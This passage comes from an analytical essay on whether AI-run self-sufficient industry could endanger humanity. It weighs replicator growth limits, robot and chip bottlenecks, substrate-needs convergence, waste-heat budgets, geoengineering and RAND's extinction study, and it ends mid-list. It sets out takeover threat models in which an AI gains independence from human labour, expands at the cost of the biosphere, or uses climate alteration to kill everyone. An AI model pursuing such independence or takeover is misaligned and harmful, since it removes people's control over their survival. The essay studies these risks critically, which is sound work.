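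To avoid this they would have to slow down. If they warmed the planet by only about 4°C, the final doubling would take around 20 months, and each earlier doubling in the heat-limited period would take half as long as the next, so the whole period would last a little over three years. Freitas gives 20 months for the entire process, but the paper's rule implies the longer figure. Either would give people time to notice, and today's instruments easily detect much less than 4°C of warming.

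The calculation depends on the replicators using energy inefficiently. Drexler thought the theoretical minimum energy requirement might be 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, a thousandth of Freitas's figure. At that efficiency, the last doubling could take about 17 minutes without boiling the oceans, though Freitas knew of no design that efficient. Detection also helps only if people have a defence ready. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, defences are feasible but would take considerable effort to develop.

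The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley doubted that such machines could exist. In 2001 he argued that a device building things atom by atom would need many tiny "fingers" to control a reaction. Because these fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit in the space, and the atoms they carried would stick to them. Drexler replied that nobody had proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes already assemble molecules precisely. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and cannot make most of what industry uses, such as steel or silicon chips.

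Smalley's objections are good arguments against a universal builder that can place any atom anywhere. They are weaker against tiny replicators in general, since bacteria exist and the fastest copy themselves in 15 to 20 minutes. But bacteria can digest only certain foods in certain conditions, and they use that food to make more bacteria. Nobody has shown that a machine could copy itself as fast and also digest almost anything or build a computer.

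Drexler later moved away from the scenario. The Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) announced *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a paper he wrote with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. They argued that molecular manufacturing does not need replicators that roam free and feed themselves. A desktop factory with fixed tools could make products, including other factories, from special chemicals that people supply. Outside that setting, it would be as harmless as an unplugged printer. In Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler called grey goo "an obsolete distraction" and was more concerned about powerful weapons that do not replicate.

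This is a strong argument that ordinary manufacturing would not produce grey goo by accident. It is a much weaker argument that nobody could build a free-living replicator deliberately, because Phoenix and Drexler do not claim that one is physically impossible. Nobody can build one now, so an AI system would have to invent the technology, starting with the laboratories and suppliers that people run.

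### The industrial explosion

A more plausible route to self-sufficiency uses robots and factories of familiar kinds. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), researchers at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argued that such an industry could grow extremely fast. In a later podcast, Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss the same three stages:

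- AI-directed human labour: people still do the physical work, but AI plans it and tells them what to do. Forethought thought that this might increase physical output tenfold within a few years.
- Autonomous replicators: robots replace the human workers and build more robots and factories. With present physical technology, Forethought estimated that such an industry could double about once a year, and faster as it improved.
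- Atomically precise manufacturing: very small machines build things molecule by molecule, with doubling times of days or weeks.

Labour limits growth today because investors can buy more machines but cannot manufacture more workers. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, since controlling a machine from a distance is a remote job. Once factories can make their own robot workers, output can grow in step with the number of machines.

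A standard formula from growth economics gives a rough check on these doubling times. When machines do all the work,

growth rate = (share of output reinvested × output ÷ capital) − wear

The world's capital is worth roughly three years of its output. If people reinvest 25 per cent of output and 5 per cent of capital wears out each year, the economy grows 3.3 per cent a year and doubles in about 21 years. If a machine economy reinvested all its output, it would grow about 28 per cent a year and double in two and a half years, even without better technology.

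To double every year, a fully automated industry would need a little more than twice today's output per unit of capital. That is credible because much of today's capital consists of houses, shops and other things that robots would not need. Forethought's estimate for the second stage is therefore reasonable if full automation is possible. Doubling every week would take more than 100 times today's output per unit of capital, which requires physical technology that does not yet exist.

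Forethought expects doubling times to fall with experience, as the costs of many products have. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20 per cent less time than the one before. After just under five years, the industry would have grown about 260,000-fold and would be doubling weekly. If it began with a million tonnes of machinery, it would by then weigh about 260 billion tonnes, more than a century of world steel production at the present rate. Mining would very probably limit growth before then. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss natural resource limits, so they do not expect the trend to continue forever.

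History provides some support for the idea that economic growth could accelerate suddenly. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson divides human history into three periods of steady exponential growth. The human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every 1,000 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial era. The doubling time fell by a factor of 250 in the transition to farming and about 67 in the transition to industry. A third transition of similar size would cut it to between three weeks and three months.

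This record is weak evidence for any particular number, because two transitions are too few to establish a pattern and the estimates for foragers are very uncertain. It is better evidence against the common assumption that growth of a few per cent a year is a law of nature.

### How fast people can build robots now

The second stage needs large numbers of capable robots. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated current robot production in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

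| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | About 16 million | About 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | About 3.5 years |

Humanoids are the fastest-growing category of robot but also the least useful. Most cannot yet do much real work, and customers buy them largely for research or publicity. Production of robotic arms, which do a great deal of real work, has grown slowly for decades. A six-month doubling time for humanoids is therefore poor evidence that machine industry as a whole is about to grow rapidly.

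Denain and Rivière then asked what would happen if robots suddenly became good enough to replace most manual workers. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest components are high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world makes about 3 million of one important type each year. Each humanoid needs six, so the entire supply would be enough for only 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think manufacturers could clearly be producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

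Those numbers are large for a new industry but small compared with the billions of people who work. If manufacturers made 10 million humanoids in one year and doubled production each year after that, they would need about seven years to make a billion.

The report estimates that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need between 40,000 and 120,000 workers, or 83 to 250 robots per worker. If humanoids took over these jobs, a robot could in principle assemble its own replacement in a few days. The difficulty is that most of the work comes before final assembly, in the mines, smelters, chip plants and machine shops that supply the parts, and robots would have to take over that work too.

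Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people manage the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots, so their figures are a good guide to the first few years after a breakthrough but could be far too low for later ones. A determined country can expand industry quickly, as the United States did in the Second World War. Its production of fighter planes was growing by 25 per cent a year before the war and nearly tripled each year during it. It also built a synthetic rubber industry almost from nothing, though this took four years, even with government money and great urgency.

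### Chips, power and mines

Reducers are a fairly easy bottleneck to overcome. Making them requires precision of thousandths of a millimetre but not a clean room, and Chinese firms are already expanding production. Advanced chips are a much harder bottleneck, and an AI economy cannot do without them because the AI itself runs on them.

The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints circuit patterns with light of a very short wavelength. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines and makes a few dozen a year. Each weighs around 150 tonnes or more and has about 100,000 parts, including mirrors that only the German firm Zeiss can make. The NASA team allowed about 3 tonnes for all the electronics equipment in its seed factory. A single lithography machine outweighs that entire factory, and a chip plant also needs hundreds of other machines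 and a steady supply of very pure chemicals.

An independent machine economy might use older chips that are easier to make, just as the NASA design used fewer elements. Its AI would then think more slowly or use much more energy, because older chips do far less computation per unit of electricity. The most important open question about closure is probably whether a capable AI could run on chips that a small, self-sufficient industry can make. The published plans for lunar factories do not resolve this question.

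Power equipment is also scarce. The International Energy Agency reported in 2025 that buyers could wait up to four years for a large power transformer, and that waiting times had almost doubled since 2021. Builders of data centres compete with electricity companies for this equipment. Money alone has not removed these delays. Tallinn told Manifold in 2026 that people were spending roughly $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, including its energy supply. Solar panels and batteries would be easier for machines to install and maintain than large power stations, but people or machines would still have to manufacture them.

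New mines commonly take more than 15 years from discovery to production, with much of that time spent on exploration, permits and finance. Machines that skipped the permits would still have to dig shafts, build roads and process ores that contain only a small fraction of useful metal. Recycling scrap would help at first, but an industry that kept doubling would soon need more metal than exists in scrap.

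Many economists expect slower growth for the reason these examples illustrate. When production needs several inputs that cannot replace one another, the scarcest limits total output, as the vitamin parts do in the factory example. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by no more than about 0.7 per cent in total over ten years. He assumed that AI would affect only a small share of tasks, so his estimate does not apply to an economy in which robots can do everything. Scarce inputs would still delay growth in such an economy, but the delay may be temporary. Shortages raise prices, which encourages people to find substitutes, as the Americans did with rubber.

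### What AI would need to do without human labour

An AI system could build on existing industry instead of starting with a 100-tonne seed factory on empty ground. The world's industry already makes all its own machines, but it depends on human workers. AI could take over their work one task at a time, which would make self-sufficiency easier to reach, but a high level of automation would not be enough. If machines did 95 per cent of the work, the same human workforce could support an economy 20 times larger, but that economy would still stop if the people left.

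| What AI would need | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The ability to design machines and plan production | Largely exists for single tasks, including parts of chip design, but nobody has shown AI running a whole supply chain |
| Large numbers of robots | Exist in simple forms, such as arms, drones and wheeled machines |
| Robots that can do skilled repairs in unfamiliar places | Do not exist as a dependable product |
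| Power without human workers | Exists for short periods, since solar panels need little attention, but people repair and replace the equipment |
| Mines without human workers | Exist in part, since some mines use driverless trucks, but people maintain them |
| Advanced chips without human workers | Do not exist, although chip plants automate much of their routine work |
| An industry that reproduces itself from raw materials without people | Does not exist, even as a small demonstration |

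General-purpose repair is the most important missing ability, because it affects almost every other row of the table. A factory can automate a task that it repeats a million times, but each burst pipe or worn bearing in an awkward place is different. Better software may solve this sooner than better hardware. Denain and Rivière mention that the company Physical Intelligence has done precise work with simple grippers, which suggests that robots may not need hands as complex as ours. If AI learned to control cheap robots well, the third row could change within a few years. The chip plants and mines would still take longer, because somebody would have to build the robots and then rebuild the plants around them.

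Machines therefore cannot sustain themselves in late 2026, but nothing in physics suggests that they never will. NASA's phase C would be a useful test of progress. Machines given metal stock and electricity, but no spare parts or human help, would have to produce a copy that could produce another. If they still needed deliveries of chips, the test would also measure how many.

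## Environmental damage as a by-product of machine activity

The fourth premise is that machines running their own industry would change the environment in ways that people cannot reverse or survive. Such industry would not necessarily harm anyone, but most defenders of the premise expect it to cause this damage without anyone intending it. A precedent occurred more than two billion years ago, when microbes began to fill the air with oxygen, a waste product of their photosynthesis. The oxygen poisoned many older forms of life, whose descendants now live mainly in airless places such as deep mud and the guts of animals.

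### Different needs

*The Control Problem* (2023), an essay by Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, uses temperature as its main example. Manufacturers melt silicon at about 1,400°C to make chips, and chips compute most efficiently when they are very cold. People can live only in a narrow range between these temperatures, and, as Tallinn argued, machines would have no reason to maintain that range.

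The difference is real but matters less than it seems. A furnace at 1,400°C sits inside a building, and chip plants keep their clean rooms at about 21°C, which is comfortable for people. Dry air without oxygen might be better for machines, since oxygen and moisture corrode metal, but painting a machine is far cheaper than changing the atmosphere. Ellen accepts that industry can control temperature and pressure locally, but argues that machines would also need countless subtler conditions, which no system could keep track of. Ellen's essay doesn't name these conditions, so this part of the argument is hard to test.

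Machines could displace people even if both had the same environmental needs, just as humans displaced wild animals that breathe the same air and tolerate much the same temperatures. Humans did this mostly by taking the land the animals lived on. Rollo points out in *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat* that humans and their livestock now make up 95 per cent of the world's mammals by weight.

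### Substrate-needs convergence

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and Ellen's mentor, developed a much more ambitious version of the argument. Landry and Ellen call it substrate-needs convergence, where "substrate" means the material a machine or organism is made of. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a series of essays on the theory, argues that no fully self-sufficient machine ecosystem can be compatible with biological life, even in principle, so the only safe course would be never to build one. *Limits to Control*, a page of definitions for the same debate, uses a low standard of safety, counting AI as safe if the conditions it causes stay within the range that humans need to survive.

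Will Petillo set out the argument in nine steps in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024), with Ellen's help but without endorsing it. It concerns a superintelligent AI that maintains itself:

1. No system can fully sense, predict or steer the world around it.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself has effects that even a superintelligent AI cannot foresee.
3. Some of these effects are new parts or programs that expand more than the AI intended.
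4. Natural selection favours them over parts that serve the AI's original goals.
5. Holding them back requires more control than any system can have.
6. They gradually replace everything else.
7. Silicon machines and carbon-based life have incompatible physical needs.
8. Machines have a competitive advantage over life.
9. The AI therefore expands until it has destroyed all biological life, whatever goals it began with.

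The selection in step 4 can happen even if the machines have no goals. Parts wear out, so a self-sufficient industry has to keep making new ones. Suppose one design of mining robot leaks a solvent that kills plants, so fewer roots block its tunnels. Robots of this design then dig slightly more ore, which lets the factories build slightly more of them. The design becomes more common even though nobody chose to kill the plants.

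Ellen reports Landry's estimate that this process would destroy the ecosystem in less than 500 years, but doesn't show how it was calculated. A simple calculation shows that the figure is not absurd. If one part in a million is of a harmful type, and that type multiplies 1 per cent faster than the others in each generation, it will equal them in number after about 1,390 generations. Ellen expects machines to reproduce hardware in days to months. At one generation a month, this would take about 116 years, or 12 years with a 10 per cent advantage.

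The AI does not have to remove every harmful part to stop such parts from spreading, just as incomplete control can stop a spreading population of copies. If the AI removes 2 per cent of the harmful parts in each generation, a harmful type with a 1 per cent advantage dies out.

### Whether a capable AI could prevent this

Both sides agree that the dispute is mainly about step 5. A critic who commented on Ellen's *The Convergent Dynamic We Missed* (2023), a shorter version of the essay, proposed several ways around it. If any one of them works, the claim of impossibility is false. Many copies of an AI could repeatedly check one another's software and shut down any copy that had changed. The AI could keep most of its industry on uninhabited planets, or move to a biological substrate. If all else failed, it could recognise the danger and switch itself off.

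Ellen replied that checking works well for simple errors, such as a bit that flips from 0 to 1, but not for the effects of a whole automated economy. This distinction is fair, because copies can share a fault. If each of ten copies has an independent 1 per cent chance of an undetected fault, the chance that all ten fail together is one in 10^20, but if every copy has the same fault, the other nine offer no protection. Even perfectly preserved software can have new effects when its environment changes. Ellen dismissed the other proposals largely on the ground that they assume an AI would stay aligned (keep goals that are good for people), which is the point in dispute.

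A critic of *The Control Problem* objected that an aligned AI in sole charge of the world would set conditions on Earth deliberately instead of leaving them to selection. Ellen answered that an AI can't track every microscopic effect of its own hardware, and that adding hardware to track them creates more effects to track. Removing the errors the AI can detect also leaves the undetectable ones to spread.

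The causes of environmental damage are probably hard to trace, but the outcomes that determine whether people survive are much easier to measure. An AI with the goal of keeping people alive could monitor air, water, temperature and harvests, and cut back its industry when any of them began to change, without first identifying the cause. It might miss something at first. Manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons as safe refrigerants around 1930, and nobody realised until 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to limit them in 1987, and the layer is now recovering. People therefore corrected a subtle global side effect after missing it for more than 40 years, though a faster industry would leave less time to correct such mistakes.

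A reader of Petillo's essay asked where to find the proof of step 5. A defender of the theory answered that the proof is written in an unfamiliar analytical language and takes patience to understand. Even if that is true, step 5 is a conjecture until other people can check a proof. Petillo claims only that the argument is plausible.

*The Selfish Machine*, by Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, describes a common reassurance from the AI researchers Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun that AI will have no drive to dominate because natural selection did not produce it. Landry's theory answers this because it concerns selection that begins after people have built the machines. It supports a warning that a self-sufficient industry would tend to drift towards its own growth unless something corrected it, but not the claim that nothing could correct it.

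### A heat budget

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe a danger that does not depend on natural selection. They imagine a superintelligent AI that keeps building power stations and computers because more of them are always useful to it. With fusion, it would not run short of fuel, but the rate at which the Earth can lose heat would limit its growth. People would die of the heat before the machines stopped working.

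Nearly all the energy that anyone uses ends up as heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, and the Earth's surface is 5.1 × 10^14 square metres, so the average is

2 × 10^13 ÷ (5.1 × 10^14) ≈ 0.04 watts per square metre

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 4 watts of extra heat per square metre, which would eventually warm the planet by roughly 3°C. The waste heat from a hundredfold increase in energy use would warm it about as much, even if the energy produced no carbon dioxide. Energy use would grow a hundredfold in fewer than seven doublings.

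| Energy use compared with today | Heat per square metre | Time at 3% growth a year | Time at one doubling a year | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.4 watts | 78 years | 3.3 years | About 0.3°C |
| 100 times | 4 watts | 156 years | 6.6 years | About 3°C |
| 1,000 times | 40 watts | 234 years | 10 years | Perhaps enough for the oceans to start evaporating away |

The last row is the least certain, because the climate would no longer respond in proportion to the heat. The outcome in the row for 100 times would be bad but not fatal to humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario requires several more doublings, each of which would take no longer than the earlier ones at a constant growth rate.

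Heat would also impair machines, but at higher temperatures than those that harm people. A healthy person cannot survive for long once the wet-bulb temperature, which combines heat and humidity, passes about 35°C, whereas ordinary chips still work at 80°C. Chips run more efficiently when they are cool, so an AI would have some reason to limit the warming, but not necessarily to a temperature that people can bear.

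Forethought estimates that a fully automated industry would double once a year, assuming robots that do not yet exist. The times in the table also start from humanity's present energy use. A machine industry starting with only the electricity data centres are likely to use in 2030 would need about 14 doublings to reach 2 × 10^15 watts, a hundred times humanity's present use.

#### Where the energy would come from

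Fuel is a more serious obstacle than the growth formula suggests. Known deposits contain about 8 million tonnes of recoverable uranium, which in ordinary reactors would produce 2 × 10^15 watts of heat for about three weeks. Breeder reactors, which get far more energy from each tonne, could extend this to about ten years. Fossil fuels would overheat the planet through their carbon dioxide long before their direct heat mattered. Overheating the planet with waste heat would therefore require fusion, or breeder reactors supplied with uranium from seawater, neither of which exists as an industry.

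Solar power adds less heat to the environment than nuclear power, because sunlight warms the ground whether or not a panel is there. A nuclear plant typically turns a third of its heat into electricity, so it releases two units of waste heat for each unit of electricity, which also becomes heat when it is used. All three units are additional, because the energy would otherwise have stayed in atoms. A fusion plant that drove steam turbines would be similar.

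A solar panel still adds some heat if it is darker than the ground it covers. Suppose 100 units of sunlight fall on a pale desert that absorbs 65 of them. Panels would absorb about 92 and turn 20 of those into electricity, which later becomes heat. The Earth would gain 27 units of heat, or about 1.4 for each unit of electricity. On dark ground that already absorbs 88, the gain would be about 0.2 for each unit of electricity.

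Using solar power to avoid this heat would require a lot of land. Nuclear plants that released 2 × 10^15 watts of heat would supply about 6.7 × 10^14 watts of electricity. To match this, solar panels that averaged 40 watts per square metre would need to cover nearly 17 million square kilometres, an area about the size of Russia and slightly larger than all the world's cropland. An AI that relied on sunlight might keep the Earth cool enough for people but leave them little land to grow food.

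#### Data centres today

The International Energy Agency reports that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. It projects that they will use about 1,000 a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI responsible for around three quarters of the increase. A thousand terawatt-hours a year is an average of 110 billion watts, or roughly 0.0002 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. That is about 0.5 per cent of the heat from all human energy use, and it would have to grow nearly 18,000-fold to reach 4 watts per square metre.

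The heat can still be intense locally. A one-gigawatt data centre campus on four square kilometres releases 250 watts per square metre, about as much as the average sunlight in a desert. The wind carries most of this heat away, so it affects the surrounding area but not the global climate.

#### Whether people would notice and regulate

At 3 per cent growth, people would have 156 years to see the problem coming, which is a long time to change course. They do not always use such time well. Governments signed a treaty on climate change in 1992, and the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by about two thirds. But governments have also made clean energy much cheaper over that period.

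If the industry doubled every year, an eight-year delay in responding would allow 256-fold growth, enough to raise humanity's heat output from 0.04 to about 10 watts per square metre. Temperature measurements would also reveal the problem late, because half the heat would come from plants built within the past year, while the oceans take decades to warm up fully. It would be much better to count power stations, which are hard to hide, and to agree on a limit while the industry is small.

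Regulation also works only if people can enforce it. Noticing environmental damage in time may be enough if machine industry still belongs to companies and runs with human permission, but it won't help if people have already lost the ability to stop that industry.

### Emissions, water and land

The direct heat from energy use is today the least important way in which machine industry affects the environment. The carbon dioxide that people have added to the air traps a little over 2 watts per square metre, more than 50 times the direct heat from all the energy they use. The carbon dioxide from burning a fossil fuel traps more heat within about two months than the burning released, and it keeps trapping heat for centuries.

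If the electricity for data centres in 2030 were as carbon-intensive as today's world average, generating it would emit roughly 450 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, a little over 1 per cent of present emissions from fossil fuels. These emissions would make climate targets harder to meet, but people could remove most of them by changing how they generate electricity. That change would not eliminate the direct heat, because all energy use releases heat, though using solar power would reduce it in part.

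Data centres also use little water by global standards. Many cool their computers by evaporating water, and a kilowatt-hour of heat can evaporate about 1.5 litres. If every data centre in 2030 removed all its heat this way, together they would evaporate about 1.5 cubic kilometres of water a year, not counting what power stations use. People withdraw about 4,000 cubic kilometres a year from rivers, lakes and wells, mostly for farming. In a dry region, though, one large data centre could strain a town's water supply.

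In the 2026 Manifold interview, Tallinn said that data centres would eventually compete with farms for land and that "agriculture will lose", because AI has no use for food. People might then starve even though nothing had attacked them. This is part of a scenario he considers unlikely, in which the economy comes to serve AI.

Tallinn is right that an AI developer would outbid farmers for a single field. A one-gigawatt AI campus costs tens of billions of dollars and might cover 400 hectares. At $10,000 a hectare, that much farmland would cost $4 million. Even at a hundred times that price, which few farmers could match, the land would cost $400 million, or about 1 per cent of a $40 billion project.

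Even if campuses can win an auction for one piece of farmland, those projected for 2030 would need very little of the world's total. At the same density, campuses able to use all the electricity projected for that year would cover around 460 square kilometres, less than a third of the area of Greater London. The solar panels to supply them would take up perhaps 3,000 square kilometres, or several times that with the gaps between rows. The world has about 16 million square kilometres of cropland, so even 10,000 would be less than a tenth of 1 per cent. If farmland became scarce, food prices would also rise, and governments can forbid building on farmland.

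Competition for land could therefore become a global danger only after the kind of growth considered in the heat budget. It might then become dangerous before heat does, since an industry that ran on sunlight to avoid overheating the planet would need the most land. Poor people would probably suffer first, as they do in ordinary food shortages, because they can't outbid richer buyers.

### Moving industry into space

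Limits on heat and land apply only to industry on Earth. In response to Tallinn, Madhavapeddy objected that an advanced AI would seek richer resources than the Earth's. This objection is especially strong for energy, because the Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light.

Leaving Earth would not take much of a large machine industry's energy. Sending a kilogram out of the Earth's gravity takes at least 63 megajoules. Even if rockets needed ten times that, launching a billion tonnes would take about 6 × 10^20 joules, roughly what humanity uses in a year. An industry with a hundred times humanity's energy supply could provide that in under four days. It could launch much less if it sent a seed factory like NASA's and made the rest from material in space.

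The first factories would be on Earth, and the damage they did would depend on when machine industry moved its expansion into space. If it moved when total energy use was ten times today's, the extra heat would eventually warm the Earth by about 0.3°C. An AI could make the move early enough to leave the planet habitable.

Ellen does not expect machines to make that choice together, and compares the idea to a population of invasive animals in Australia deciding to leave for another island. Machines that stayed near existing mines and factories would multiply at first, while those that left would have to start again. This is a good reply if machine industry consists of many competing populations, but it is weaker if a single AI is in charge, or if a few can make and enforce an agreement, because they could forbid expansion on Earth.

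### Whether AI might spare the Earth

Some researchers think that even a partly misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what its makers wanted, might choose to leave the Earth alone. If it could use the rest of the solar system, giving up all the sunlight that reaches the Earth would reduce its energy supply by less than a billionth. Even a slight concern for people or wild nature, which an AI might pick up from human writing, could therefore be enough for it to spare them. It might also spare people as part of a bargain, for example to reassure other powerful systems that it keeps its promises.

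Yudkowsky replied in a 2024 essay that an AI wouldn't leave the Earth its sunlight just because it would lose little by doing so. A man with $170 billion doesn't give $77 to every stranger who asks, although that is about the same fraction of his wealth as the Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's total output. He is right that the AI would also need some reason to care. But very rich people do give money away, some of it to protect forests and animals that are of no use to them. The comparison therefore leaves open whether an AI would care a little or not at all, and nobody knows how to predict that.

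At the start, an AI would also give up more than a billionth of its available resources by sparing the Earth. Until it has built something in space, it has only the Earth's resources, so sparing the planet means growing more slowly for a time. A few years of delay would matter little to an AI that expected to last for billions of years and had no rivals, but could matter a great deal to one that feared a competitor might overtake it. The Earth is therefore most likely to be spared if one patient system is in control, and least likely during a race.

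An AI might also preserve less of the environment than people would want. It could keep a few protected regions, or a small human population in enclosed habitats, using far fewer resources than preserving the whole biosphere would take. Even on an undamaged Earth, people would be unable to defend their environment and would depend on the AI continuing to leave them alone.

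## Deliberate alteration of the climate

Warming the planet with waste heat would take an industry many times larger than today's. Deliberately changing the climate could take far less industry, because a small change in how much sunlight the Earth reflects, or in how much heat the atmosphere traps, affects the whole planet. A government, a company or an AI system might therefore be able to do this long before machine industry could change the climate by accident.

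### Kinds of geoengineering

The World Climate Research Programme, an international scientific body, defines geoengineering as "deliberate large-scale manipulations of the planetary environment" that aim to counteract human-caused climate change. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, a collection of articles from the think tank Carnegie Europe, uses this definition. It leaves out anyone who wants to make the climate worse, so "geoengineering" here has the wider sense of any deliberate, large-scale alteration of the climate or atmosphere. There are three main kinds:

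- Reflecting sunlight sends a little more of the Sun's light back into space, which cools the planet. Specialists call this solar radiation modification.
- Removing carbon takes carbon dioxide out of the air and stores it, for example in trees or rock.
- Adding warming gases traps more heat. Nobody proposes this as climate policy, but someone might do it to cause harm.

Carbon removal is too slow to make people lose control of the climate. Lazard, Bissett and Dyke (2025), in *Geoengineering*, put the present rate at about 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, mostly from planting trees. At that rate, removing one year's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels would take about 17 years.

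Reflecting sunlight works much faster. The Earth absorbs an average of about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre. Reflecting another 1 per cent of that would roughly balance the effect of the carbon dioxide people have added to the air, which the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025) puts at about 2.3 watts per square metre. The best-understood method is stratospheric aerosol injection, which would spread tiny reflective particles in the stratosphere, above most weather. Volcanoes sometimes do the same. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the world by up to about half a degree over the following year or so.

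Lazard reports that climate models and past eruptions suggest aerosol injection could start to lower global temperatures within months. It would also be cheap for an intervention of this scale. *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (Horton, Smith and Keith, 2025) puts the direct cost at tens of billions of dollars a year, and the climate scientist Keith Shine puts it in the low tens of billions in Sky News' *Reflecting sunlight into space could 'buy time' against global warming* (2025). Twenty billion dollars is about 2 per cent of what Tallinn says people now spend each year on AI infrastructure.

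The cooling would reduce global rainfall more than an equal cooling from lower carbon dioxide levels would, and it would not remove the carbon dioxide that is making the oceans more acidic. Its regional effects are uncertain and depend on where people release the particles. Models show that releasing them in only one hemisphere could shift tropical rainfall a long way.

### What happens if the cooling stops

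The particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so someone would have to keep replacing them for as long as the extra greenhouse gases remained. The Royal Society expects that this could take many decades or even centuries, and that nobody would know at the start how long it would take.

If the injections stopped suddenly, the climate would warm within one or two decades to nearly the temperature it would have reached without them. Researchers call this termination shock. A summary from the University of Exeter puts the warming at 1 to 2°C within a couple of decades, or roughly 0.5 to 1°C per decade. Even the lower rate is more than twice the present one. Ecosystems would suffer most, because forests and reefs cannot move or adapt that quickly.

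People could stop the injections safely if they did so slowly. Phasing out 1°C of cooling over 50 years would add only 0.2°C of warming per decade, although phasing out 3°C at the same pace would take 150 years. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that termination shock is less likely than many people fear, because particles already in the air would keep cooling the planet for months after an interruption, giving people time to restart the injections. Their argument depends on somebody having spare aircraft and being free to use them.

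| Kind of geoengineering | When temperatures would respond | How long the effect would last after people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Reflecting sunlight | Within months | Mostly gone in one or two decades |
| Removing carbon | Over decades | As long as the carbon stayed in storage |
| Adding long-lived warming gases | Over years to decades | Centuries or longer |

The two faster kinds would therefore trap people in different ways. Stopping a system that reflects sunlight would be dangerous, so people would depend on whoever runs it. Ending the release of warming gases would not help much, because the gases already in the air would continue to trap heat.

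### Who could do it

Nobody could cool the whole planet today, because the necessary aircraft do not exist. Horton and colleagues considered who could build and use them for a demanding programme to cool the world by 1°C by 2050. They consider such rapid cooling unwise, but chose this case because some influential people are discussing something similar.

The programme would need a fleet of just under a hundred to several hundred planes that can carry heavy loads to high altitudes. Only ten countries have the aerospace industry to make them: the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan, Brazil, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. Of these, Horton and colleagues think only the United States and China could go ahead against strong opposition. The others depend too much on those two. If India tried, for example, China could cut off the chemical ingredients that Indian drug companies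 need.

On this analysis, companies and rich individuals could not deliberately alter the climate alone either. They might be able to pay, but aircraft makers rely on their governments for money and permission. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) likewise reports a Harvard finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature.

*Highly decentralized solar geoengineering* (Reynolds and Wagner, 2019) suggested that private groups might bypass governments by using large numbers of small high-altitude balloons. This is possible in principle but very hard to do at a useful scale. Horton and colleagues' programme would need at least a million tonnes of material a year. If each balloon carried 5 kilograms, that would take more than 500,000 launches a day, which any government would notice. A small group can start without permission,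 but a government can then stop it. After the US start-up Make Sunsets released a few balloons in Mexico in 2022, the Mexican government announced a ban on such experiments.

### RAND's study of extinction

RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explained the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Vermeer and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. A single convincing scenario would disprove it.

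The team asked only whether an AI could succeed if it tried, and not whether it would try. They also counted nothing short of the death of every human being, so a disaster that destroyed civilisation but left survivors did not qualify. They examined three threats:

- Nuclear weapons: the team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with them. Even if an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, some people would probably survive the blasts, the fallout and the cold that followed.
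- Pathogens: the team could not rule out extinction, but thought it would be very hard to achieve. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the population. An AI would have to find and kill people who had isolated themselves.
- Geoengineering: the team judged that ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, even if AI accelerated it, because people could move to places that remained habitable, such as the polar regions. But there are much stronger greenhouse gases than carbon dioxide that last for centuries or longer, and enough of them could leave no habitable place at all.

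Geoengineering was the most serious challenge to the hypothesis. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling it "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The same passage describes AI's role as unclear. The finding mostly concerns the atmosphere's vulnerability to anyone who can secretly run a large enough chemical industry, with or without AI.

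#### What an AI would need

Vermeer and colleagues concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of the three routes:

- the objective of causing extinction
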